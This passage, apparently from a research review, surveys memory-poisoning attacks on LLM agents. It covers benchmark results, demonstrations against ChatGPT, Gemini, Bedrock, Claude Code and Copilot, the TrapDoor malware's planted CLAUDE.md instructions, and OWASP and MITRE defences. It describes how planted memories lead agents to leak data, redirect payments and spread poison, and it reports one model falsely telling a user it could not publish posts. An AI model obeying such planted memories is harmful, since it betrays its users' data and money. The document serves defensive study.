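| A-MEM | 70.0 → 38.0 | 8.2 → 4.7 | 46.8 → 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 → 5.3 | 2.7 → 1.5 | 25.0 → 12.9 |
| Letta | 55.7 → 7.9 | 14.3 → 0.0 | 37.9 → 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 → 19.4 | 6.4 → 2.6 | 32.3 → 21.8 |
| Memora | 74.4 → 44.2 | 8.4 → 5.3 | 60.5 → 45.2 |

Both kinds of reach fell in every system because the search found the poisoned entries less often among so many others. The writing stage had hardly changed, and in A-MEM and Memora the agent was about as likely as before to act on poisoned entries it was shown.

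Letta went from the highest share of affected tasks to none. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core blocks and how it summarised new material, so the poison usually didn't become permanent. This fits the all-or-nothing pattern above, but they didn't test the explanation separately. A count of zero in 124 runs also doesn't rule out a small risk.

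Memora shows why the two kinds of reach need to be read together. The attack worked in only about one in nineteen later tasks, but 45.2 per cent of trajectories, which averaged about 21 later tasks each, contained at least one success. A low rate per task can therefore still be serious when one success is enough to do harm, as with a bank transfer.

Timing has a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues planted the tuned text halfway through the single-area trajectories instead of at the start, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46.3 to 6.7 per cent in Letta and from 29.8 to 23.4 per cent in Memora. In Mem0 it rose slightly, from 21.0 to 25.0 per cent. A store that already holds memories therefore protects some designs a great deal and others very little.

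The earlier conversations in this experiment were general chat, such as documentary recommendations, and had little to do with the planted tasks. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested competition from memories on the same subject. They repeated the patient-swapping version of MINJA, the attack that uses ordinary queries, on a hospital-records agent. For each new request, this agent finds the three closest past requests by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) and shows them to the model.

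In tests by Sunil and colleagues, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B when the memory started empty and there were two attack requests. When the memory started with six honest entries, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.7 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama. Honest records about the patient resembled a new question about that patient more closely than the attacker's records did, so they filled the available retrieval slots. Increasing the attack requests from two to four made no significant difference.

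Loading more entries restored some of the attack's success. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 6 per cent with three entries to 20 per cent with five and 38 per cent with ten. On Llama, it rose from 0 to 13 and then 27 per cent at the same settings. Six legitimate entries and four attack requests make ten, so the last setting probably loaded the entire store, and poisoned entries no longer had to compete to be retrieved. Even then, the legitimate entries helped, since the success rate stayed well below its level with an empty memory.

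Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital's millions of records would make the attack very hard. Their experiment can't establish that. It used one pair of patients, six existing memories and models that are now old. In the example they give of the two-request attack, even the shortened request still contains the false explanation, whereas the original MINJA keeps cutting until the request looks normal. A large store also doesn't guarantee many entries about a particular patient, and a newly admitted one may have none. Their result does agree with the earlier finding by Dong and colleagues that more ordinary requests weakened the patient-swapping attack, and with MemoryDojo. (They also tested a defence that scores how far each entry can be trusted, which belongs with the automatic checks discussed later.)

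### When every session loads the whole memory

Other entries can crowd out a poisoned one only if the software selects which entries to add to the prompt. Many agents keep their memories in a text file that the software adds to every prompt, so a poisoned line is included each time, whatever else the file contains.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *After the Attacker Leaves* with CarryoverBench, a benchmark of 101 attacks set in everyday jobs such as paying bills, shopping and managing e-mail. In 36 of them, the planted text is meant to get into the memory file of Nanobot, a small open-source agent. The researchers then opened five fresh sessions, one after another, with no further input from the attacker.

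In this study, the models showed no measurable decline over five sessions in how often they acted on planted text they had saved. GPT-5.4 saved the text in only 3 of the 36 cases, but acted on all three in every session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 8 and acted on 6 or 8 of them each session, while Qwen3-235B saved 24 and acted on between 14 and 17. For most models, the main obstacle to an attack was getting the text saved, and the later step of deciding whether to act on it added little protection.

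This happened because the model received nearly identical input in all five sessions. The file didn't change, the conversation history started empty each time, and the researchers repeated the same follow-up request. That request also suited the planted entry. Xu, Wang and colleagues therefore call their figures for memory an upper bound on what would happen with a normal mix of requests. Nanobot's software also contributes, because it directs the model to apply saved preferences as standing instructions, without asking for confirmation.

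Another 30 attacks targeted a file of scheduled tasks. The agent reads this file when a timer wakes it, so these attacks don't depend on a suitable request from the user. On every model, at least 80 per cent of those planted worked.

GLM-5 was less predictable. It saved 9 of the 36 planted memories and acted on 4 in each session. From the logs, it seems never to have judged the memory itself suspicious, but it hesitated before sending anything to an unfamiliar address and turned to the user. In one run, it told the user that it had no means of publishing posts, although it had published some in the previous session. This avoided forwarding the company's posts to the attacker but left part of the user's job undone. When the timer started the agent with no user present, GLM-5 carried out all 12 of the scheduled tasks it had saved.

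Xu, Wang and colleagues told three of the models at the start of each session that they could inspect and correct their stored files and challenge suspicious entries, but no model voluntarily changed or deleted anything. Prompt warnings and labels that marked stored notes as untrusted often reduced how many attacks were saved, but rarely stopped the ones already in the file.

Dash and colleagues isolated the effect of the agent's design by running the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. They tested both agents on the 3,240 cases in their benchmark, MPBench. Averaged over both agents, the malicious content reached memory in 50.5 per cent of cases. In 41.1 per cent of those cases, it influenced a later, related session.

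The rates differed widely between the agents. Hermes saved the malicious content in 66.7 per cent of cases and acted on 64.7 per cent of what it had saved. The figures for OpenClaw were 34.3 and 17.4 per cent. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products gives an overall success rate of about 43 per cent for Hermes and 5 per cent for OpenClaw. Hermes has looser rules about what to save, and it puts a copy of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Dash and colleagues conclude that writing to memory freely and recalling it automatically help an agent with long tasks but also make it easy to poison.

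They used only one model, so the size of the gap may not hold for others. Hermes was the riskier agent in their comparison but the safer one in CarryoverBench. When Xu, Wang and colleagues moved their 36 memory attacks from Nanobot to Hermes, the success rate fell from 52.8 to 27.8 per cent on Qwen3-235B and from 22.2 to 5.6 per cent on Sonnet 4.6. They attribute the drop to the models' own caution, which Hermes's larger set of tools seemed to bring out.

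### How poison outlives its first entry

An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may also create new records that contain it, so the memory can persist even if the original entry doesn't. Suppose a planted note makes an agent send a copy of every report to an outside address. The next session summary will probably mention that address, and a later search may find the summary instead of the note.

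Yang and colleagues found that, with the plain text, 18 to 40 per cent of the sessions that loaded poison loaded at least one such later entry, depending on the memory system. With the tuned text, the range was 37 to 63 per cent. Most of these sessions also loaded the original. Sessions that loaded only later entries were rarer, but they reached 17.5 per cent in Graphiti with the tuned text, and deleting the original would not have protected those sessions.

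MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record it passes to the memory system after each session. Poison can therefore spread only if it reappears in the agent's actions, its writing or a tool result, or if the memory system merges it into other entries. It might spread faster in an assistant that stores its full context, including retrieved memories.

Yang and colleagues suggest that copies also make the instruction more convincing, because several matching entries look like an established rule. The tuned texts produced both more copies and more harmful actions, but the copies may not have caused the actions, since more persuasive wording could explain both.

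An attacker can also plant instructions that make the agent renew them. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) planted text telling the agent to return to the attacker's web page during each task. Each visit gives the memory system a new copy to store. They tested this on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash with a sliding-window memory, which keeps only the most recent text up to a fixed length. Ordinary planted instructions disappeared as new text pushed them out, but the self-renewing instructions remained in every round of a test that ran for more than 20 rounds.

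A sliding window is a crude form of expiry, and this attack defeats it by renewing the entry before it expires. But the renewal stops if the attacker's page goes offline or the agent loses access to it.

The same study also tested a searchable store of 3,000 entries. After 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead the agent to the attacker's page, the store held about 240 copies of the self-renewing text, versus about 100 for ordinary injections. When the system loaded 50 entries for an unrelated request, about 23 were malicious. Few real users would visit a hostile page 300 times, so the test shows the effect of saturation but not how easily it happens.

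Rewriting removed much of this poison. The attack succeeded about 77 per cent of the time when the agent stored its raw history, about 12 per cent when it stored reflections on its work, and between 3 and 15 per cent when it stored more heavily refined lessons. The planted text was long and conspicuous, and summarising tended to discard it as noise.

Poisoned content that survives a summary may be harder to recognise because it has lost its suspicious wording. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) call this memory laundering in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. They ran paired online discussions between AI agents, changing only whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. The other agents worked from a running summary. Summaries of the hostile discussions contained no insults and passed a standard toxicity check, but the agents that read them still wrote more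 hostile replies than those in the matching constructive discussions. Removing the hostile text before summarising reduced the effect substantially, whereas cleaning the finished summary could leave it in place. The experiment tested tone, not planted instructions, but a false preference could plausibly pass through a summary in the same way.

The wording of the saved note can also give a claim more authority. In one CarryoverBench run, Qwen3-235B read a forged customer question on a product page and saved a note about where to send payments. In the next session it ordered a keyboard, directed the payment to the attacker's address, and explained that it was following the standing note in memory.

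A poisoned memory may become more entrenched in agents that refine their own procedures. Hermes can turn a finished task into a reusable skill and revise the skill each time it runs. Dash and colleagues point out that the revision process treats any step that ran without an error as validated. Hermes would therefore trust a malicious step more with each use if it never caused an error, and later steps might come to depend on it. The researchers inferred this from the design and didn't measure it over many revisions. They did find that Hermes created the poisoned skill in 58.3 per cent of attempts and later followed it in 61.7 per cent of those cases.

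Poisoned content can also show up more often as it passes between agents. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) set up a chain of four agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, and planted false content only in the first. The false content showed in that agent's output in 40 of 100 runs, and in the next three agents' outputs in 47, 72 and 75 runs. Some later agents must have picked up material that had no visible effect on the first agent's answer, so inspecting that answer alone would have missed it.

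### Which contents last

A planted memory can be a fact, a preference, an instruction or a style of speaking, and a model doesn't treat them all alike. The conference abstract for *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* stated that false facts self-correct when they conflict with a model's knowledge, while preferences, instructions and personas persist without weakening. Wang's full paper, from August 2026, withdraws part of this claim.

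Wang planted different kinds of content at the start of a conversation, added unrelated exchanges, and checked whether the content still affected the answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, with ten trials of each kind, the model rejected false facts (for instance, that the capital of France is Lyon) both at the start and ten turns later. Planted instructions and a preference for one programming language each persisted in all ten trials. A persona, such as a habitual way of signing off, affected the answers in nine of ten trials at the start but in only one after ten turns.

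Three other models, tested over 20 turns with five trials each, did not follow this pattern. Two small versions of Qwen2.5-coder didn't use the false facts at first but were using them in every trial by the end. They never followed the planted instructions, and the persona disappeared. GPT-4o-mini never used the false facts, but by the end it followed the instructions and kept the persona in every trial. Only preferences lasted on all four models.

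These results come from small samples and small, older models, and they cover turns within one conversation, not memories that a later session reloads. Wang's explanation is still useful. A model can check a claim about France against what it learned in training, but training didn't teach it whether this user likes a certain brand, so it has nothing to check a preference against.

By the same reasoning, many of the facts an attacker would want to plant in an assistant's memory should behave like preferences. An invented debt, a wrong product number or a changed payment address doesn't contradict the model's existing knowledge, so that knowledge can't protect against it as it does against errors about capital cities.

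In MPBench's tests on Hermes, memories planted through explicit commands influenced 86 to 93 per cent of later related sessions once stored. False facts presented as ordinary policy influenced 42 per cent, and invented records of past successes 35 per cent. On OpenClaw, plainly worded commands also had more influence than false facts (44 per cent against 6 per cent), but commands that waited for the user to agree to something influenced only 14 per cent of sessions. False facts and invented records therefore seem less reliable for the attacker than plainly worded commands. But on Hermes they were almost as easy to plant as commands, with 64.5 per cent of the false facts and 73.3 per cent of the invented records reaching memory.

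Poisoned content can come from an ordinary user as well as an attacker. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a user who insists that throwing belongings away is never correct, and an agent that writes this into the user's profile. In a later conversation, the agent relies on the note without access to the original exchange. It has stored a claim it only went along with, and its training gives it no way to know whether the user would still say so.

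## Has this happened to real products?

Researchers have repeatedly poisoned the memory of publicly available assistants. Companies have tried to plant recommendations in people's assistants, and criminals have planted instructions in files that coding assistants read. None of this establishes that anyone was harmed, and as of early December 2026 there seems to be no public case with an identified victim.

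### Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Gemini

The security researcher Johann Rehberger began testing ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI launched it, and in May 2024 he published *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* on his blog, Embrace The Red. He found that a Google document mentioned in a chat, or an uploaded image, could make ChatGPT save false memories about the user. He created dozens at once, and could also delete every memory the user had. Web pages were harder to use, because ChatGPT read the planted instruction but didn't call the memory tool. He sometimes got past this by pairing the instruction with a request to create an image.

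ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice that users could click to see the change. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

By September 2024 Rehberger had a more serious version, which he described in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the stored entry was an instruction to put an image from the attacker's server into each reply, with the user's text in the image's address. Loading the image, which could be invisible, sent that text to the attacker. ChatGPT loaded the entry into every new conversation. In Rehberger's demonstration on the macOS app, a single visit to a hostile page leaked everything the user typed afterwards, along with ChatGPT's answers.

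Rehberger had reported the image trick to OpenAI in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory. In December 2023 OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display, but only in the web version. The iOS app stayed vulnerable, and the macOS and Android apps launched with the same gap. OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, three months after Rehberger sent it the full demonstration.

That fix closed the route data took out of the app. Rehberger pointed out that web pages and documents could still write memories, so attackers could still plant false facts and biased preferences. The live check by Pulipaka and colleagues in 2026, described earlier, suggests this was still true well over a year later.

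*ZombieAgent*, a later demonstration by the security company Radware (separate from the *Zombie Agents* paper), also brought back the leak. A file that the victim shared with ChatGPT caused it to save an instruction to memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering any question, and in the demonstration that task was to leak sensitive data.

Google's Gemini generally didn't call sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while processing untrusted material, a protection that ChatGPT lacked for documents and images. In February 2025 Rehberger showed a way around this in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini include in its summary an instruction to save certain facts if the user gave a simple reply such as "yes".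 The summary ended with an offer to tell the user more. When the user accepted, Gemini treated the save as the user's own request.

The stored facts were that the user was 102 years old, had a nickname, liked ice cream and cookies, and believed the Earth was flat. Rehberger then asked Gemini his age and got the false answer. No data leaked, and the attack needed the user to continue the conversation, so it was much milder than the one on ChatGPT. Gemini also displayed a notice, with a link to the saved information, whenever it wrote to memory. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low, and announced no fix but left open the possibility of one. Rehberger objected to the rating because the effect on one person could be significant even if such attacks were rare.

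### A booking assistant that leaked its user's trips

In October 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a memory that is written after the conversation rather than during it. The team built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that companies use to create their own agents. When a session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise it and adds the summary to the assistant's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

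In the test, the victim asked the assistant to read a web page containing invisible text. The text imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the instructions in the summarising prompt, so part of the page looked like an instruction to the summariser. The assistant's visible reply was normal because the planted text had nothing to do with the user's question. But the summariser included the attacker's instruction in its summary under an invented heading, and Bedrock stored the summary.

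Several days later in the scenario, the victim came back to book a trip. The assistant made the booking correctly, but it also used its tool for reading web pages to send the attacker's server a web request with the booking details in the address. The victim saw no sign of this.

Each user of the assistant had a separate memory, which confined the damage to one person but didn't prevent the attack. Unit 42 had not turned on Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for harmful input. The demonstration therefore shows what can happen to a minimally protected assistant on a commercial service, but it is weak evidence about assistants that companies have configured more carefully.

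Unit 42 stressed that it hadn't found a vulnerability in Bedrock, and reported no change to the service. Amazon replied that developers could easily reduce the risk by turning on the filter's protection against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agreed that the built-in protections can stop this attack, but didn't publish a test with them turned on.

### Claude Code and Microsoft 365 Copilot

A coding assistant often has permission to install software, which gives an attacker another way to reach its memory. Researchers at Cisco found such a route in Anthropic's Claude Code and called it MemoryTrap. One of them describes it in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). (OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks.)

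A developer copies a project from the internet and asks Claude Code for help. Claude Code finds that some software packages are missing and suggests installing them, and the developer agrees. Malicious content then reaches Claude Code's memory and its global hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. Because Claude Code placed user memories in its system prompt, the content gained the authority of standing instructions. It remained active in other projects and after a reboot.

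Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gives a poisoned memory less authority, though it doesn't by itself stop a malicious package from writing one.

Microsoft (June 2026) says it has added protections at the writing stage in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. Its account draws on cases reported by Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror, but describes a hypothetical attack in which hidden text in a shared document leads to a leak of the user's schedule days later. Copilot now runs classifiers that look for prompt injection and remove it before anything enters memory. A second check compares each explicit memory write with what the user was trying to do. Copilot also logs memory updates so that an organisation's security staff can investigate them. Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks these measures stop.

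### Companies that plant their own recommendations

The clearest evidence of planting outside research is an earlier study by Microsoft's Defender security team (February 2026) of what Microsoft calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. The practice closely resembles the invented Larkmoor Travel case in the first section, but the companies are real.

Most major assistants accept links that open a new chat with a prompt already filled in. A company puts such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. When a visitor clicks the button, the assistant opens with a prompt to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor gets the summary and may not notice the second request.

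Such a link avoids one of the usual protections. An assistant can treat text in a web page or document as less trustworthy than the user's own words, but the link's text arrives in the user's input field, so it looks to the assistant like a request the user typed. A user can see what the text asks for by checking the link before clicking or by reading the whole prompt.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, law and software. Several prompts promoted sites with medical or financial advice, and one came from a security company. The most aggressive contained instructions for the assistant to store whole passages of advertising copy.

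Companies don't need much skill to do this. The researchers traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a ready-made package for adding these buttons to a website. Such tools are marketed as a way to build a site's presence in AI memory, much as search-engine optimisation is marketed as a way to move a site up in search results.

The count shows that businesses are trying to influence assistants' memories, but not whether they succeed. Microsoft didn't publish how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the request, or how many later recommendations changed. It did show one assistant that, after a click, had a fictional test website listed in its memory as a trusted source. It also found that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot.

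The false preferences that Pulipaka and colleagues tested often swayed answers to related requests. But most of these were specific claims about the user, and a general note that a website is trustworthy may have less effect.

The figure of 31 companies is also hard to extrapolate from. The researchers looked at links in e-mails, so they would have missed any button that appeared only on a website. The queries they published for other security teams search for words such as "remember" and "trusted". If they used similar queries in the study, they would have missed prompts with different wording.

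Microsoft reports that every case involved a legitimate business. But the researchers were counting promotional prompts, so this finding can't show whether criminals use the same links for other purposes. The harms described in the study, such as a small business losing its reserves on a poisoned investment tip, are hypothetical.

### Malware that writes instructions for coding assistants

Criminals have also targeted the files that coding assistants read. In May 2026 the software security company Socket identified one such campaign, which it named TrapDoor. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers published at least 34 malicious packages, in more than 384 versions, on three public repositories where programmers download code. The packages were disguised as tools for people working on cryptocurrency or AI. Once installed, they searched for passwords, access keys and crypto wallets.

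Some of the packages also planted hidden instructions in CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules files, which developers use to give standing instructions to the coding assistants Claude Code and Cursor. The planted text told the assistant to run a "security scan" that collected secrets and sent them to the attackers. The attackers also proposed adding such files to well-known open-source projects, including LangChain and Langflow. Socket thinks they were probably testing whether the files would be accepted as ordinary contributions.

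TrapDoor wrote to instruction files, and the reports don't mention any writing to the memories that assistants save for themselves. Assistants treat both as trusted text in later sessions, but the malware edited the instruction files directly. No model had to select the text for saving, so making models more cautious about what they save would not have prevented the edits.

The instruction files were also only one of several ways TrapDoor persisted on a computer. The malware could steal secrets without help from an assistant, and The Hacker News does not report how many assistants followed the planted text. TrapDoor is good evidence that criminals consider these files worth attacking, but weak evidence of how well the method works.

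*Your AI agent's config is now the payload*, from another security company, Tenable, describes another example, in which worms spread between an organisation's code repositories through the configuration files of coding assistants. Tenable concludes that attackers now target these files deliberately.

### How common are real attacks?

In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (IT Pro, November 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says attackers don't yet use memory poisoning widely. He thinks it is still mainly security researchers who demonstrate it, which gives organisations time to prepare. He expects attackers to adopt it as a quiet way to keep their access to a system, because a poisoned memory works without a malicious program that has to stay running.

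This is one practitioner's judgment, not a count of incidents, but other recent coverage is consistent with it. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories*, from September 2026, reports research on 2,614 simulated attacks. The travel-booking attack that the security company Forcepoint published in August was also a constructed scenario. Forcepoint published it with a proposal, covered by TechRadar, to give each memory a risk score.

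Kasabji's assessment is consistent with the Microsoft study if "attackers" means criminals. By early 2026, ordinary companies were already trying to plant memories for commercial advantage. TrapDoor is stronger evidence against the assessment, but only if instruction files count as memory.

The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most kinds of attack. Ransomware victims see a ransom demand, but someone who books with a company their assistant recommended has no reason to suspect anything. Kasabji notes that there may be no malware, stolen password or hacked account for ordinary security tools to find. By the time the effect appears, the user may have forgotten the page that caused it, and an investigator can trace it to that page only if the memory system recorded where the entry came from. Some harm could therefore have gone unnoticed, although nobody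 has shown how much.

### What OWASP and MITRE recommend

Two catalogues that security teams use for planning now have entries on memory poisoning. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a list of techniques for attacking AI systems, which files the problem under AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080). MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines this as manipulating what an agent's model reads to change the agent's behaviour persistently. One sub-technique covers long-term memory, and another covers earlier messages in the same conversation. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Memory*, a planted memory may, for example, leak private conversations or promote the attacker's agenda. Rehberger's ChatGPT attack leaked conversations, and the "Summarize with AI" buttons try to promote an agenda.

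PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, lists the memory technique's maturity as "demonstrated". The recommended defence is Memory Hardening. According to PromptRiskDB's copy, developers should require outside authentication and validation before a memory changes, check the meaning of retrieved memories before the agent acts on them, and have a way to monitor and repair the store. Most of this is review in the sense used here, and the description doesn't mention expiry.

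OWASP (2025) gives broader advice in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, launched in December 2025. The sixth entry, ASI06, is Memory and Context Poisoning. OWASP tells developers to scan new entries before saving them, keep users' sessions separate, limit how long they retain data, record sources and watch for suspicious updates. It also warns against automatically feeding an agent's own output back into trusted memory, which is how poison spread to new entries in the MemoryDojo tests. A summary by a security vendor, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, adds decay for unverified entries and human approval before an agent uses a high-risk memory.

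OWASP has also released Agent Memory Guard, an open-source program that puts part of this advice into practice. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes it as a layer between the agent and its memory store that screens everything going in or out.

In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, the developer Will Velida checks his own health-tracking assistant against OWASP's list and finds that it meets only some of the recommendations. The assistant stores each conversation in its own database partition and doesn't save the raw results of its tools. But it saves messages without scanning them, and old conversations never expire. Velida suggests deleting them after 90 days, though he hasn't made that change. He also found that all sessions share one temporary cache of tool results, so a result from one session could turn up in another. He accepts this because he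 is the only user, but notes that it would be a real problem in an assistant with several users.

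## What goes wrong when several users share one memory?

A shared memory lets an assistant apply a solution found for one user to another's task. But an entry that was right for one user can be wrong for another, and an attacker who gets one entry into the memory can affect everyone who shares it.

### Why teams share memory

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, already works this way. GitHub (2026) describes a memory that several agents write to and read from, so the agent that reviews code can use what the coding agent learns about a project. Each code repository has its own store. According to *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), GitHub turned the feature on by default in March for individual subscribers to two paid plans.

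Blockchain News reports that in GitHub's own trial, developers merged 90 per cent of the coding agent's proposed changes when the agent had memory and 83 per cent when it didn't. The trial compared memory with no memory, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from sharing.

When users share a memory store, anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to write an entry that others will read, as in the MINJA attack. The damage from each entry also grows with the number of readers. In the earlier invented example, an entry already in the store took effect in 54 per cent of related sessions. If twenty colleagues each had one related session, the entry would affect about eleven of them.

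GitHub limits this risk by letting only people with permission to change a repository create memories there. As a test, it also planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent parts of it. The agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the entries in every test case. This result is encouraging for facts about code, which an agent can look up, but a false note about how the team likes to work may have no code to contradict it.

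Few memory systems are designed for groups. Yang, Lai and colleagues point out in *GroupMemBench* that both the systems and their benchmarks assume one user talking to one assistant, although real deployments often involve groups and channels.

### How an honest request misleads a colleague

A shared memory can cause errors even if nobody attacks it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, give the example of three people who ask a hospital-records agent how many patients there were "last year". The agent takes this to mean the previous calendar year and correctly tells the first person that there were none. The second person explains that they mean the past 12 months, for which the correct count is two. The agent stores that exchange. When the third person asks the original question, the agent finds the stored exchange, uses the second person's meaning of "last year" and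 wrongly answers two. The third person cannot tell from the answer that the meaning has changed.

The researchers call this unintentional cross-user contamination. To measure it, they ran the same later request twice, changing only whether the earlier colleague's exchange was in the store. If $S$ is the store before that exchange and $S^+$ the store after it, the two answers to a later user $u$ with request $x$ are

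$$y^- = f(u, x, R(S, u, x)) \qquad y^+ = f(u, x, R(S^+, u, x))$$

where $R$ retrieves entries and $f$ is the agent. They used only requests that the agent handled correctly with the clean store, and ran each pairing three times. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which the added exchange changed the outcome for the worse.

They tested three kinds of contamination:

- **Semantic:** the agent picks up someone else's meaning of a term. One user wanted microbiology cultures to count as lab tests, and the next user's list of the most frequent lab tests then included them too.
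- **Transformation:** the agent picks up a way of processing or presenting results. One user wanted a number of hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who needed the number got "nonzero" instead of 1.
- **Procedural:** the agent picks up a way of working. One user wanted each patient counted only once per procedure, and the agent then ranked procedures that way for someone who wanted every occurrence counted.

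Two of the three test sets used EHRAgent, an agent that writes code to query hospital databases and stores past questions with the code that answered them. The databases were MIMIC-III and eICU, which both hold intensive-care records. The third test set was a simulated Slack workspace where the agent saw everyone's past messages. Contamination occurred in 59.6 per cent of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7 per cent on eICU and 57.4 per cent on Slack.

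Yang, Li and colleagues wrote 34 requests containing a local convention and deliberately paired them with similar later requests, so these rates don't estimate how often colleagues mislead each other in practice. The hospital agent's memory held only five entries and the agent loaded four of them, so the colleague's record was very likely to be included. The rates are therefore closer to how often an agent uses a record it has loaded than to end-to-end success rates, and they come from one older model, GPT-4o. They do show that an agent often applies someone else's stored convention as if it were the current user's.

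Many of the errors were also hard to spot. On eICU, 98 per cent of the failures were confident wrong answers. Failures were easier to notice on MIMIC-III, where 41 per cent produced no answer, often because the altered code failed to run on a more complicated database.

### Rewriting records before sharing them

Yang, Li and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a language model rewrites each exchange before the system saves it to the shared store. The rewrite keeps the general task and its solution but removes the user's own definitions, formats and working habits. If the model can't separate the two safely, the system saves nothing.

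The table gives contamination rates in per cent before and after adding this step:

| Test set | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slack | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |
| eICU | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| MIMIC-III | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |

The shared material on Slack was conversation, so deleting the sentence that stated a convention usually removed the convention itself. The hospital agent's records also contained code, which the rewriting step left largely unchanged.

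In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration value had changed and said that only the size of the change mattered. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest value from the highest. The rewriting step removed the user's remark, so the stored question looked general, but the code still calculated the range. A later user asked for the ordinary change from the first value to the last, which was −1, but the agent reused the code and answered 26.

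A better filter could in principle find conventions that occupy one identifiable place in the code, such as a rounding function. But a procedural convention may shape the whole program, from the order in which it combines tables to the way it counts, so there is no single line to remove. This probably explains why procedural contamination fell so little on both hospital databases. The agent also seems to copy stored code more readily on MIMIC-III, where queries often combine three or more tables and writing new code is harder.

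### Group members who set rules for everyone

In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of shared conversation with a hostile member in the group. The attacker sends the agent an ordinary-looking message proposing a rule for everyone, such as adding a certain link to all reminders. The agent accepts the rule and later applies it when serving other people. The group shares one conversation history, which keeps influencing the agent after the attacker stops writing.

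The group tasks were adapted from existing tests for single-user agents and covered airline bookings, office work and Slack. With one attack and one ordinary task in each run, the attack succeeded in 84.9 per cent of cases on Claude Sonnet 4, 69.4 on GPT-4.1, 51.0 on GPT-4.1-mini and 18.8 on GPT-4.1-nano. An input filter designed to catch prompt injection lowered these figures to 56.3, 43.3, 30.7 and 6.8 per cent. When five tasks ran at once, most successful attacks affected at least four of them.

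The same models resisted standard prompt injections well. On Slack, text hidden in material the agent read controlled Sonnet 4 in 1.0 per cent of cases, whereas a message from another member did so in 98 per cent. Defences against prompt injection are meant to stop a model from obeying documents and tool results. A group member's message is an instruction from a real user, and blocking all such messages would make the agent useless. Patlan and colleagues trace the weakness to training, which teaches models to distinguish the developer, the user and the assistant, but not one user from another.

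These models are old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. The researchers also attacked two agents in public use, Continua and ElizaOS, on their own Discord server. After they bypassed Continua's safeguards against this kind of transfer, the agent put the attacker's link into another member's reminder. ElizaOS sent cryptocurrency to another account.

One proposed defence sorts users into groups by task and shows the agent only the current group's history. No attack succeeded against it in tests, but it can't stop an attacker inside the same group. It also reduced the share of Slack tasks the agent completed from 81.3 to 66.7 per cent, partly because sorting errors hid information that users needed.

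### False claims inside a successful record

Some teams of AI agents save the full record of each task they complete successfully and consult it in later tasks. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) tests what happens when one of the agents is malicious. The malicious agent helps the others reach the right answer, but it also adds a false statement about a question that will come up later. Because the answer is correct, the system saves the whole discussion, including the false statement.

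The team consisted of three agents running on GPT-5.4-nano, which debated multiple-choice questions and then voted. Ahn and Chang compared three ways of presenting the same false claim, and counted how often the team switched from a correct answer to the attacker's wrong one. The results, in per cent, were:

| Question set | Claim made directly | Claim in memory, attacker absent | Claim in memory, attacker points to it |
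|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | 3.6 | 22.9 | 32.5 |
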